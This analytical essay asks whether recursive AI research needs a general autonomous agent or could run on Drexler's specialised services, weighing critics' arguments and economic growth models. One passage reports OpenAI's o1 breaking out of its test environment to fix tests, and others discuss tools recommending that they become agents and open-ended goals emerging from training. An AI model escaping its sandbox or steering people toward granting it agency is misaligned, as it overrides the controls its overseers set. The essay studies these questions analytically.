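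Services can exchange work only if somebody can specify their interfaces, meaning an agreed form for what goes into each service and what comes out. The 2015 paper sketches such a system for engineering. One program discusses drawings with the user, and another turns the discussion into a formal specification. Design generators then propose solutions, which evaluators score using simulations. A curator stores the good designs in a catalogue, so the system gains experience even if each specialist starts every job in the same state. Engineering suits this approach because physics provides exact measurements. An instruction such as "find a promising research direction" is harder to pass between programs. Drexler says that a task can have a clear focus without a formal specification, and translation is an example, because nobody has formally defined a good translation. But a translation is still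 easier to check than a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong.

Automated research also requires dividing up the work and combining the results. Drexler assumes that *coordination can itself be a service*. In 2015 he called breaking a task into smaller ones "itself a specialty", and in 2019 he described complex services as combinations of narrower ones, some of which coordinate others. He points to companies and markets as human examples. These show that specialists can achieve a great deal together, but people, who are general agents, run both companies and markets. The examples therefore don't show that narrow coordinators could do the same job. Critics argue that a good enough coordinator would amount to the general agent that Drexler wants to leave out.

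His syllogism also requires that AI can automate the last human tasks. He expected people to remain essential in the short term, because defining the search space for architecture-search programs and inventing fundamentally new methods would depend on human insight "for some time to come". Faster automated testing could still help, because people would learn sooner which of their ideas worked.

Drexler describes the long-term result as "asymptotically complete" automation, meaning that AI would cover more and more tasks, at higher and higher levels, with no fixed end point. An asymptote is a line that a curve approaches without ever reaching, though Drexler admitted in the 2018 talk that he was probably abusing the term. In his view, people can stay in any role, and their work would probably move from technical implementation towards describing tasks and judging results. He also argues that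 their oversight need not slow basic research.

Suppose that an advance once took 1,000 hours of human work. If automation cuts this to 100 hours, people make ten times as much progress per hour of work, and if it cuts it to 10 hours, they make a hundred times as much. Progress per hour can keep rising this way without human work ever reaching zero, so Drexler's claim that the yield per unit of human effort could rise "without obvious bound" is compatible with people staying involved. But an intelligence explosion is about progress per year, which would also rise a hundredfold in the second case only if the same people kept working the same hours, and if experiments and computing power kept up with them.

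Finally, Drexler assumes that specialised systems stay competitive. He compares them to race cars and buses, neither of which can do the other's job. Developers who care about cost will remove abilities that a task doesn't use. This assumption is plausible if specialists are cheap to develop, or if each is used often enough to repay its development cost. It is less plausible if fifty specialists cost far more to develop than one general model that does all fifty jobs adequately.

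The assumptions matter in different ways, because each failure would bring back a different part of the AGI agent or weaken the loop.

| Assumption | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| Developers can separate the tasks | One system may have to handle the whole research problem, which brings back unity |
| Somebody can specify the interfaces | Systems need enough generality to work from vague instructions |
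| Coordination can be a service | The coordinator has to be general and autonomous |
| AI can automate the last human tasks | The loop still needs no AGI agent, but people may keep it too slow for an intelligence explosion |
| Specialised systems stay competitive | Companies build general systems, even if the loop could work without them |

None of these failures would require a system to rewrite itself, so self-modification is the part of the AGI agent that Drexler can most safely leave out. He would have to add open-ended goals back only if a capable coordinator tended to develop them, and that claim would need a further argument like Omohundro's.

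### Drexler after language models

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, one month after Drexler's report. In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report section by section. He thought its abstract picture of AI development still fitted well, although he had not anticipated anything like language models. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

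Drexler conceded that language models significantly weakened his complexity argument, because they showed how one system could have broad abilities without anyone first building each ability as a separate component. He didn't think this was decisive. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, but he still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable than a well-organised set of task-focused ones. He added that general models made specialisation easier, because developers could adapt one model to many narrow roles with extra training or just instructions.

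The concession weakens Drexler's argument about some properties of an AGI agent more than others. In 2019 he could say that generality, autonomy and self-modification would all make a system harder to build. Since then, training on enormous amounts of varied text has turned out to produce generality fairly easily, so he can no longer rely on the claim that a general system must be harder to build. But a general model still doesn't rewrite its own weights or pursue goals beyond its assignment unless something else makes it do so. His argument about autonomy and self-modification is therefore about as strong as before.

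Drexler's later essays accommodate general models by treating breadth as one more role. He introduced a June 2025 essay in *AI Prospects*, his online newsletter, with the words "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* he writes that coordinating tools is itself a task, and that "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool". He then describes language models as powerful general interfaces that write code, use tools, help to train other models and understand what people want. The two statements are compatible if he means that people use general models for recursive improvement but that it does not require them. But describing how heavily researchers rely on general models does little to show that they could do without them.

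The essay's best evidence for narrow tools comes from the history of deep learning. Researchers once worked out by hand, for each family of models, the equations for adjusting the weights during training. Theano, an early software library with no general intelligence, automated this mathematics, which let many more people build neural networks. Drexler also says that better methods of choosing hyperparameters are often at least ten times as efficient as trying every combination on a grid. In both cases people decided what to do with the time they had saved. These examples show that narrow tools can speed up research a great deal, but they don't test whether narrow tools could also make those decisions. Drexler himself says that relieving one bottleneck brings only incremental change, whereas relieving all of them would be revolutionary.

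He has conceded nothing on self-modification. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a summary of his essays from January 2026, he writes that AI can speed up its own development without a breakthrough in "self" improvement, and asks, "where is the self?" He describes many models, copied across machines and combined in thousands of ways, and says each model can stay fixed while it works. In a related essay, *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, he argues that as AI makes AI development easier, the question changes from what people can build to what they should build first.

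## Objections that services need general agents or turn into them

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) criticized Drexler's account in *Comments on CAIS*, but he was broadly sympathetic to the idea that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. He suggested that a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to do most of their work, without understanding the law as people do. His doubts were about what comes later, and he summed them up as a dilemma. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

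Critics who say that services can't compete with agents often argue both that services couldn't do the research and that people will build agents instead. Only the first claim would show that automating AI research requires an agent. If a team of services needed twice as much computing power as one agent to do the same research, companies would probably choose the agent, but the services could still automate AI research.

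### Work that is hard to divide

Ngo's example of a task that can't be divided among services was the article he was writing. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from conversations and essays, and he had to keep it in mind most of the time, revise it as he wrote, and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He couldn't see how several services would share the job of understanding a high-level idea, or how a single service that did all the understanding would pass the result to the one that wrote the article.

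Ngo objected to the requirement that people specify, or at least understand, what each part of an AGI does and how it connects to the others, not to the idea that an AGI would have parts. End-to-end training, in which one network learns the whole path from raw input to final output, was already beating systems whose stages people had designed by hand. Ngo thought this was because people aren't clever enough to know which internal structures work best. And if any useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and calling the lobes services wouldn't make the combination any safer.

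Drexler answers that end-to-end training applies to a particular task, while general ability covers many tasks. A car that learns only on roads will rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, which is common on playgrounds, so it would do better with a separate model of how people behave. A system for theoretical physics might have trouble discovering the mathematics it needs, but it could use another system specialised for mathematics. Drexler adds that distinct components can still be closely integrated in their algorithms and internal representations.

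Drexler's most interesting example is a 2017 translation system with thousands of small networks. A managing component chose several of them for each fragment of a sentence. During training, the networks came to specialise in different features of grammar and meaning. Drexler takes this as evidence that dividing the labour helps even in a task that looks indivisible. But the example supports Ngo's view at least as well, because nobody assigned the networks their roles and they all learned together inside one system.

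In a 2019 review of Drexler's report on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander raised a different problem. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from. People handle these with common sense, which Alexander thought comes from knowing something about thousands of subjects, from gardening to ballistics. AI research has many problems like this, since promising ideas are often untried. According to Alexander, Drexler agrees that such tasks may need systems that have fairly complete models of the world and can learn as they work, but he doesn't think those systems have to be agents.

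Ngo and Alexander make a good case that at least some of the systems that do research must be general, but a weaker case that research needs a single unified system. Even if one system has to understand the whole of a research project, a laboratory can give five hundred projects to five hundred systems, much as a university gives each doctoral student a project. A system can also complete an indivisible project without rewriting itself or having goals beyond the result.

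### The system in charge

Somebody still has to decide what the five hundred systems work on. Ngo argues that combining services to perform well on new tasks would itself require a broad understanding of the world. He imagines an overseer service that can do this for any task. It would need superhuman planning ability, and its training would have to cover arbitrarily long periods of activity so that it could carry out and monitor complex plans. If the overseer had goals, it could use all the other services to achieve them.

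Drexler also divides the overseer's job into tasks he describes as bounded: consulting users, choosing and configuring systems, supplying them with resources, monitoring quality, pooling data, and upgrading services. He thinks managing specialists requires only a little of their knowledge. The manager of a chemical plant, for example, doesn't need most of what the chemist or the accountant knows.

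Part of coordination could be a kind of search. A neural network can represent requests and services as lists of numbers, with similar items close together. Another program can then find the services nearest to a given request. Drexler cites a method that the Chinese company Alibaba used to recommend products. It finds a hundred close matches among more than ten million items in milliseconds.

This works if a suitable service exists and the request describes the real problem. A research director often has to notice when the request is mistaken. Suppose a model is learning badly and the staff ask for a better optimiser, but the real cause is that thousands of documents appear twice in the training data. A matching program would find them a better optimiser and leave the duplicates in place. Noticing the mistake takes some knowledge of both the data and the training process, and enough independence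 to question the request.

Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer out of bounded services, and said their real disagreement would then be about how well such an overseer could compete. In a six-month research programme, for example, one service could write the plan and stop. Each week, a second could compare the results with the plan, and a third could revise the plan. No service would work for more than a week at a time, but the programme would keep the same aim for six months. Some understanding may be lost at each handover. Good records would reduce the loss, but nobody can say in general how much would remain.

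The overseer objection therefore implies that automated AI research needs generality and, if people are not making the decisions, autonomy. The systems would have open-ended goals only if somebody supplied them. Ngo gives the example of a company whose AI systems replace its chief executive and are told to do something like "maximise shareholder value". He reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous. But a laboratory could run just as well on bounded instructions.

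### One system for many jobs

Ngo's next argument is about efficiency. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If fifty services all need to read technical English, reason about causes and write code, merging them would probably be more efficient than developing the same abilities fifty times. A merged system that could pick up new tasks as quickly as people do would be more efficient still, because nobody would have to retrain it. Ngo says that such a system would be the sort of AGI that people usually worry about, rather than an AI service.

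That last step doesn't follow, because a system that can learn any job is general but might not choose its own projects or have any aims beyond them. It could still be a service in Drexler's sense if each of its jobs were limited. Drexler has since accepted that one model can fill many roles.

In 2019 Drexler relied on a service that develops new services to handle new tasks. Developing a service takes time, data and computing power. Ngo's argument is particularly strong for research, because a research question that comes up once can't spread that initial work over many uses, as a task that comes up a million times can.

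*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) found that one language-model agent, playing all the roles in turn within one conversation, performed about as well as a team of agents built on the same model. It also cost less, because it could reuse its computation on earlier text. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents do better on questions that require several linked steps when both sides get the same budget of reasoning text. One of its team designs gives each worker a subtask and a description of what to deliver, and a final model combines the answers. This design is very close to the kind of specified interface that Ngo doubted.

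*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes a more optimistic case for teams. It argues that a team of specialised models can beat a generalist on complex tasks, as human specialists do on an engineering project, and that a second agent can check the first one's work. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compares six team designs with a common controller on ten benchmarks. It notes that earlier systems showed that a single controller with good tools can be competitive.

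The two results in favour of single agents suggest that splitting a task among several agents often isn't worthwhile. But they provide little evidence about narrow services, because the teams also consist of general language models. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* also notes that one model can't fully reproduce a team of different models, since different models can't share their stored computation. Drexler's collection of different specialists is closer to that kind of team.

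A related objection is that researchers might discover one powerful learning algorithm that can master any subject. Somebody could then build a general agent directly, without first building up services one at a time. They would have a strong incentive to do so, because the existing services would not yet have captured most of the economic benefits.

But developers could also use the same algorithm to train each service separately, which is how Drexler usually responds when someone assumes a breakthrough. This is a good reply to the claim that the loop would need an agent. It is less reassuring about timing, because a sudden discovery could make capable agents possible almost as soon as capable services.

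Large language models, which got their broad abilities from one training method, are a partial example of what such an algorithm could produce. The merging argument and the single-algorithm argument are both reasons to think general systems are more likely. To some extent, they also support expecting a single unified system, because one set of weights does many jobs, though separate copies can still work as separate services.

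### Tools that choose what to do

The debate about whether AI needs to be an agent is older than Drexler's report. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was then called, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He complained that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His model for a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide.

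In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains it to a person. Programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out in nearly all modern software, so Karnofsky thought a tool should be the default picture of AGI as well.

Many people told Karnofsky that AGI would almost certainly come from an AI rewriting its own code, and that this process would inevitably produce an agent. He rejected both claims. He thought developers could plug a tool into a powerful self-improvement process that stopped after a set number of rounds and produced a new tool, in which case even self-modification wouldn't require an agent.

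Yudkowsky replied that a planner would have to do much more than score a list of options. It took mathematicians and programmers about thirty years to show that every position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in at most twenty moves. A planner that could beat humanity at such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own programs. He also pointed out that most software acts without a person approving each step, as when a computer moves data around in its memory. These are good reasons to expect a capable tool to make many choices on its own. But they don't show that it has to modify itself, and Yudkowsky observed that people had proved the Rubik's Cube result without modifying themselves.

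The pseudonymous essayist Gwern went further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and argued that agents are better at thinking as well as acting. A system learns more efficiently if it can choose what to compute, which examples to study, how to adjust its training and which experiments to run. Gwern's examples include AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. It first learned to predict moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that never appeared in those games.

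A system can need far fewer examples if it picks them itself. Suppose a material fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and an engineer wants to find that temperature to within a degree. Testing random temperatures would take roughly a thousand tests. But if each test is halfway between the highest temperature known to be safe and the lowest known to cause failure, ten tests are enough, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. Gwern cites the general result for a toy problem, which is that the number of examples needed to reduce the error to ε grows like 1/ε if somebody else picks them, but only like log(1/ε) if the system does.

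However, a program that keeps testing the halfway point is nothing like an AGI agent. It chooses its own data, but it has no general knowledge, and its only goal is to find the temperature. Many of Gwern's examples are similarly modest, such as networks that pay more attention to one part of an image than another, programs that adjust the settings of a training run, and programs that search for better architectures. Drexler counts architecture search among his services. These examples show that letting systems make choices helps, but most of the choices are narrow, and a programmer set the options in advance.

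Gwern also offers a "trivial" proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can do anything a tool can by choosing only to answer questions. The proof assumes, as Gwern says, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares only the best possible systems and ignores the resources they require. Gwern admits that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train, but expects their advantage to grow as hardware and datasets improve.

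Alexander wondered how far agency can be separated from thinking. People and animals choose what to attend to, and people also choose which books to read and whose advice to ask. AI systems had solved very difficult problems without making such choices in an agent-like way, and he didn't know whether that could continue. Much of AI research is deciding what to look at next, so a research loop that runs without people needs some system that can do this over long periods. This is the best argument for autonomy, though it leaves open how much of the deciding a fixed search program could do.

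### Where open-ended goals might come from

Research systems might develop goals beyond their assignments as a side effect of training, even though none of these arguments shows that they need such goals. Alexander suggested that agents might be easier to "evolve" than services. If developers trained a general reasoner in simulated worlds, the process would resemble human evolution and might produce similar drives, which the developers might not notice or might not consider a problem. Ngo pointed out that humans, the only known example of general intelligence, became intelligent through fairly unconstrained interaction with the world and pursue open-ended goals.

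Drexler accepts that human-like learning may be essential to general intelligence. He describes existing methods that train agents to seek out new experiences, which he is willing to call curiosity. But he argues that developers can apply skills from open-ended learning to bounded tasks, and that extracting a skill from a trained system can be easier than learning it from experience. In his view, a system could learn an unlimited number of bounded tasks without acquiring anything like a person's life goals. This is plausible, but even if training need not produce such goals, a particular training process still might.

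*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It mentions an evaluation in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This is good evidence that models can pursue an assignment by means their developers didn't intend, but weaker evidence that they have open-ended goals, because o1 was still trying to complete its assignment.

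### Building agents anyway

Even if services could do all the research, people might want agents for other reasons. Gwern observes that users generally want results rather than advice. The value of human supervision can also fall as AI improves. In chess played by teams of people and computers, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

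*Tools want to become agents* adds that a planning tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. If somebody asks it for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources at hand, the tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act as an agent. The person could refuse, but might not want to if a competitor was likely to accept. Ngo also expected researchers to be biased towards agents, because people naturally think in terms of individuals with goals.

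Drexler replies that military and economic competition rewards good, cheap, reliable services, whatever kind of system provides them. This reply is convincing only if services match agents on quality and price, which his critics dispute. Alexander thought that if services were less effective, there would eventually be pressure to build agents, and he said he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed. Drexler does expect somebody to build AGI agents unless others prevent it, so the two sides disagree more about when and why this will happen than about whether it will.

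Finally, Ngo predicts that unified agents would overtake services even if services came first, because the agents would have a more efficient internal structure and would try harder to improve themselves. A related prediction is that systems made of separate parts will come first because they need less computing power, and that integrated systems will replace them once developers have enough data and larger models.

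This could be true without the loop needing an agent. Suppose that services double the pace of AI research every year. Four years later, somebody builds an agent that starts from the original pace and doubles it every six months. The agent catches up after another four years, but by then the services have made research 256 times as fast. An agent built with the services' own methods would start much further ahead and could overtake them sooner. In both cases the services would have started the explosion, though the agent might control the later part.

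### What the loop can measure

Tom Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automated AI research might not lead to superhuman ability in almost everything, although Ngo and Drexler both assume it could. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Reed predicts that automated researchers in an isolated datacentre would produce systems that score ever higher on tests but still couldn't cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a Fortune 500 company.

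Reed starts from the idea that getting good at most things requires practice. Programming is unusual because the internet contains an enormous amount of code, and writing code is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. No public archive records every step of closing an investment deal or negotiating with a militia. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He says a more efficient learning algorithm wouldn't solve the problem, because even a huge gain in efficiency is useless without any relevant data.

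Reed doesn't think simulations would solve the problem either, because automated researchers couldn't tell whether a simulation rewarded the right behaviour in a job they didn't yet understand. He points out that automatic grading is unreliable even for software, since human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that AI graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. Nobody knows what customers will think of a new product until they can buy it, so even a perfectly intelligent simulator couldn't supply the answer in advance. Reed concludes that general superintelligence will require years of putting AI to work in the real economy.

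One reply is that an AI could leave the datacentre very good at learning and then pick up everything else on the job, as intelligent people do. Reed answers that the researchers would need a wide range of real problems to find out which learning method was best. This is a serious difficulty, but it may not be fatal, because a method that works well on many kinds of technical problem might also work well on other kinds.

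His argument is weakest for AI research itself. Much of that research happens in the datacentre, so automated researchers can run a real experiment to see whether a new optimiser trains a model faster. AlphaGo also shows that a system can create its own practice if exact rules decide who has won. It is harder to tell whether a model has become more capable in general, because researchers have to rely on tests that somebody has chosen.

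Reed's argument therefore allows for an explosion in programming and some parts of AI research, but not one that quickly spreads to everything else. It applies to AGI agents as much as to services, since an agent rewriting its own code in the same datacentre would lack the same data. Drexler's model at least includes a way to collect that data, because his development services learn from how people use their products. But progress would then depend on how quickly customers adopted new systems and shared the results, making it much harder to fit years of progress into a few months.

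Reed's view is also in tension with the case for general systems. Ngo and Alexander expect generality to help because knowledge and skills carry over between tasks. If they carry over well, a general system could succeed at many jobs for which it has little direct data, and Reed is too pessimistic. Otherwise, systems will have to learn each job from its own data, and AI development will look more like Drexler's growing collection of services. Skills might also carry over well only within technical work, in which case general research agents could greatly speed up AI research while still having to learn most other jobs slowly, by doing them.

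## What growth models say the feedback loop needs

Economists who model an intelligence explosion usually leave open what kind of AI does the research. They ask whether better AI adds research labour faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. Many of them start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones used in 1995 to explain economic growth. For AI software, it looks like this:

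growth rate of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, so doubling it lets the same chips do twice as much AI work. L is research labour, and c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace, and lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as A grows. If β is 0.5, a team of fixed size makes progress half as fast once A has quadrupled. The equation resembles Bostrom's formula, but researchers can try to measure the quantities in it.

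If AI supplies all the labour, the amount of labour (L) is computing power multiplied by software efficiency (A), as Ord explains. With a fixed number of chips, L therefore rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Researchers often write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

For example, if λ is 1 and β is two thirds, r is 1.5. When A doubles, labour doubles too, but ideas become about 1.6 times as hard to find, so progress is about 1.26 times as fast as before. If β is 1.5 instead, ideas become 2.8 times as hard to find, and progress slows to about 70 percent of its earlier pace.

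Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson follow such a loop over time in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so it takes two months. The same chips can now run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, they take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. But if each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Taken literally, this would mean infinite efficiency by then. Nobody expects that, because physical limits would slow progress first.

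### Estimates of r

When λ is 1, r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Researchers can therefore estimate r from past progress made by human researchers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, did this for several fields, using the number of researchers as the input. It estimated 1.4 for computer vision, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently trial-and-error learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

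Forethought thinks these figures leave out a lot, such as better post-training and entirely new abilities, and puts r at about 1 to 4. It then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for their experiments and might have found much less without it. Whether an r below 1 is a serious possibility depends on this adjustment, which is a judgement rather than a measurement.

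Progress could still be fast if r were below 1. If the first doubling after full automation took a month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35 percent longer than the last, but software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Forethought thinks AI now improves at roughly that rate from better software and more hardware combined. If r were 3, the next three doublings after the first would take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

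*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer estimate that counts computing power as well as staff among the inputs. It takes both software efficiency and research effort to have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of about 1, on the boundary. The result depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. The paper also cites an estimate of tenfold a year, which would give a return of about 2.1, and one of 2.5-fold a year for pre-training at the largest scales, which would give about 0.8.

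They then estimate how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research productivity, a gain of about 15 percent per point. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If AI made no difference to researchers' productivity at the start and quadrupled it by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, productivity rose by about 9 percent per point.

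Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is rising. The latest point could therefore be close to the threshold even if the average over 16 points is well below it. The threshold is also uncertain. It would fall to about 7 percent under the tenfold estimate of software progress, with everything else unchanged, and the loop would already be strong enough.

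### When AI does only part of the work

If AI can do some of the tasks in AI research and people have to do the rest, how much research speeds up depends on whether more AI work can make up for a shortage of human work.

In the least favourable case, research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, so the work left to people limits the pace, as in the project that instant coding could make only twice as fast. If a fraction f of the work is automated, research can go at most 1/(1−f) times as fast, which is 10 times at 90 percent automation and 100 times at 99 percent. The gain is smaller if researchers get in one another's way when they all turn to the remaining tasks. With λ at 0.5, ten times the labour makes progress only about three times as fast.

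With f fixed, this ceiling rules out endless acceleration, because labour stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find, but years of progress could still be compressed into months. Forethought estimates that software progress currently amounts to one doubling every six months. Starting from that pace, with r at 1.5 and λ at 1, if AI suddenly took over 90 percent of the work, research would start ten times as fast and fall back to its original pace after about a year. By then software would have improved about 32-fold, which would otherwise have taken two and a half years. At 99 percent, it would improve a thousandfold in thirteen months instead of five years. Both figures assume that chips and training time don't limit progress.

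In a more favourable case, AI can partly make up for scarce human work. Economists often represent this by multiplying the two kinds of labour together:

L = A^f · H^(1−f)

H is the fixed amount of human labour. If f is 0.9 and A rises a thousandfold, research labour rises about 500-fold, compared with at most tenfold under fixed proportions. Putting this L into the growth equation gives a growth rate proportional to A^(fλ−β), so progress accelerates if f · r is greater than 1. If r is 1.5, this requires AI to do more than two thirds of the work.

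| r | Each doubling, with full automation and λ = 1 | Share of tasks AI must do for progress to accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Takes 35% longer than the last | No share is enough |
| 1 | Takes the same time | No share is enough |
| 1.05 | Takes 3% less time | More than 95% |
| 1.5 | Takes 21% less time | More than 67% |
| 2 | Takes 29% less time | More than 50% |
| 3 | Takes 37% less time | More than 33% |

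The case for specialised services therefore depends on how much of the research they can't do. Suppose narrow services could do 90 percent of AI research and general research agents could do 99 percent. Under fixed proportions, the agents could speed up research ten times as much as the services. In the more favourable case, where r is 1.5, both would produce accelerating progress, though the agents would do so somewhat faster. If r were 1.05, only the agents would pass the threshold.

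Which case is more realistic depends on the task. Services that are poor at judging which ideas are promising can compensate by testing hundreds of them if each test takes an hour on a few chips, but not if each takes a month on ten thousand chips. The share f can also rise as AI improves. Under fixed proportions, raising f from 90 to 99 percent and then to 99.9 percent raises the ceiling tenfold each time, so what Drexler calls asymptotically complete automation could support a very strong loop even if people never left it.

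Narrow tools can also run out of things to improve. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until the other parts hold back further gains. If chip-level code already runs at half its maximum speed, even a perfect search program can only double that speed. They expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently, and smaller gains in designing architectures.

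### Where agency enters the models

The growth equation has a term for research labour but none for agents, so the labour could come from people, copies of one model or thousands of narrow programs. Agency becomes relevant in definitions of full automation. Forethought defines ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation) as systems that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Its example with the papers divides ASARA into separate AGIs, each able to do every research task, but only as a simplifying assumption. Cunningham and colleagues require AI that can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost.

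A set of services could in principle meet either definition. The services would have to divide an investigation among themselves, like those that planned, checked and revised the six-month research programme, and then handle whatever assignment came next.

The collection as a whole must therefore be general and able to work without a person directing it. Neither definition requires one system to do everything, rewrite itself or have goals beyond the assignment. Ngo and Drexler disagree about whether any single service must be general, and the growth equation can't settle that question.

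The equation does help with a different objection, that services would waste effort on coordination. If a set of services always needs twice as many chips as one agent for the same research, the company gets half as much research labour from its chips. Progress is slower, but r doesn't change, so the loop can still accelerate. The problem is worse if each additional service makes the others harder to coordinate, because that lowers λ. With β at two thirds, a fall in λ from 1 to 0.6 would reduce r from 1.5 to 0.9, and progress would slow down over time. λ could also be low for copies of a single agent if they all tend to think of the same ideas.

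The models also suggest that the feedback loop doesn't need AI with abilities as broad as AGI's. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish abilities that help improve algorithms from those that matter to the wider economy, and their condition for acceleration includes only the first kind. AI might therefore improve very quickly at programming, mathematics and AI research while remaining mediocre at most jobs, much as Reed predicts. This supports Drexler's claim that AI research doesn't require universal competence.

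### Computing power for experiments

Both services and agents would need computing power to test their ideas. If research labour can substitute for experiments, for example through more careful design, millions of AI researchers could make fast progress on a fixed number of chips. Otherwise, they would mostly wait for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, here how far companies shift from staff to computing power when computing power becomes relatively cheaper. If the elasticity is above 1, the two can replace each other fairly easily, and an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware requires only that r exceed 1. If it is below 1, computing power limits progress, which could then accelerate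 only if ideas got easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

Their two models produced opposite results. The first measured raw computing power and produced an elasticity of 2.58. The price of computing fell far relative to wages, and companies bought much more of it per employee, as one would expect if computing could substitute for employees. The second model measured how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew, and the elasticity was about zero.

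Both results are weak evidence, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. That assumption is hard to reconcile with an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues that in 2024 OpenAI spent about 90 percent of its research and development computing on experiments and only 10 percent on final training runs. The first result also depends on how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1.

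In the intermediate case, where the elasticity is exactly 1, the mathematics is the same as for partial automation. If computing power accounts for a share γ of research effort, progress accelerates when (1−γ) · r is above 1. With r at 1.5, computing power's share must be less than a third for progress to accelerate, even if AI does all the human work. But applying this condition to Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 would count the shortage of chips twice, because Forethought already lowered the range to allow for it.

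Forethought suggests several ways around the shortage of computing power. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could find bugs before a run begins and stop the run as soon as the result is clear.

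In Whitfill and Wu's second model, the first two of these don't help enough. Better software reduces the compute a given experiment needs, but it also makes the largest models more powerful, so an experiment at the new frontier takes the same share of the company's chips as before. Learning from experiments a thousandth of the size would be a large gain, but only once. To keep the loop accelerating, researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. The dispute is therefore largely about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the frontier.

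Cunningham and colleagues discuss research showing that many past algorithmic improvements helped large models much more than small ones. If this continues, better algorithms may be of limited use until companies have more chips to train with. But researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. An AI company with a fixed supply would have reason to look for other kinds.

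A self-rewriting agent would have no more chips than a set of AI services in the same datacentre. But the less computing power there is for each idea, the more it matters to choose experiments well, and that may be where general systems have the greatest advantage.

### Training time

Even a perfect research team has to wait for its models to train. If every generation needs months of pre-training, the feedback loop can complete only a few cycles a year. Forethought replies that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, they could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. They could also rely more on changes that need little training, such as better scaffolds.

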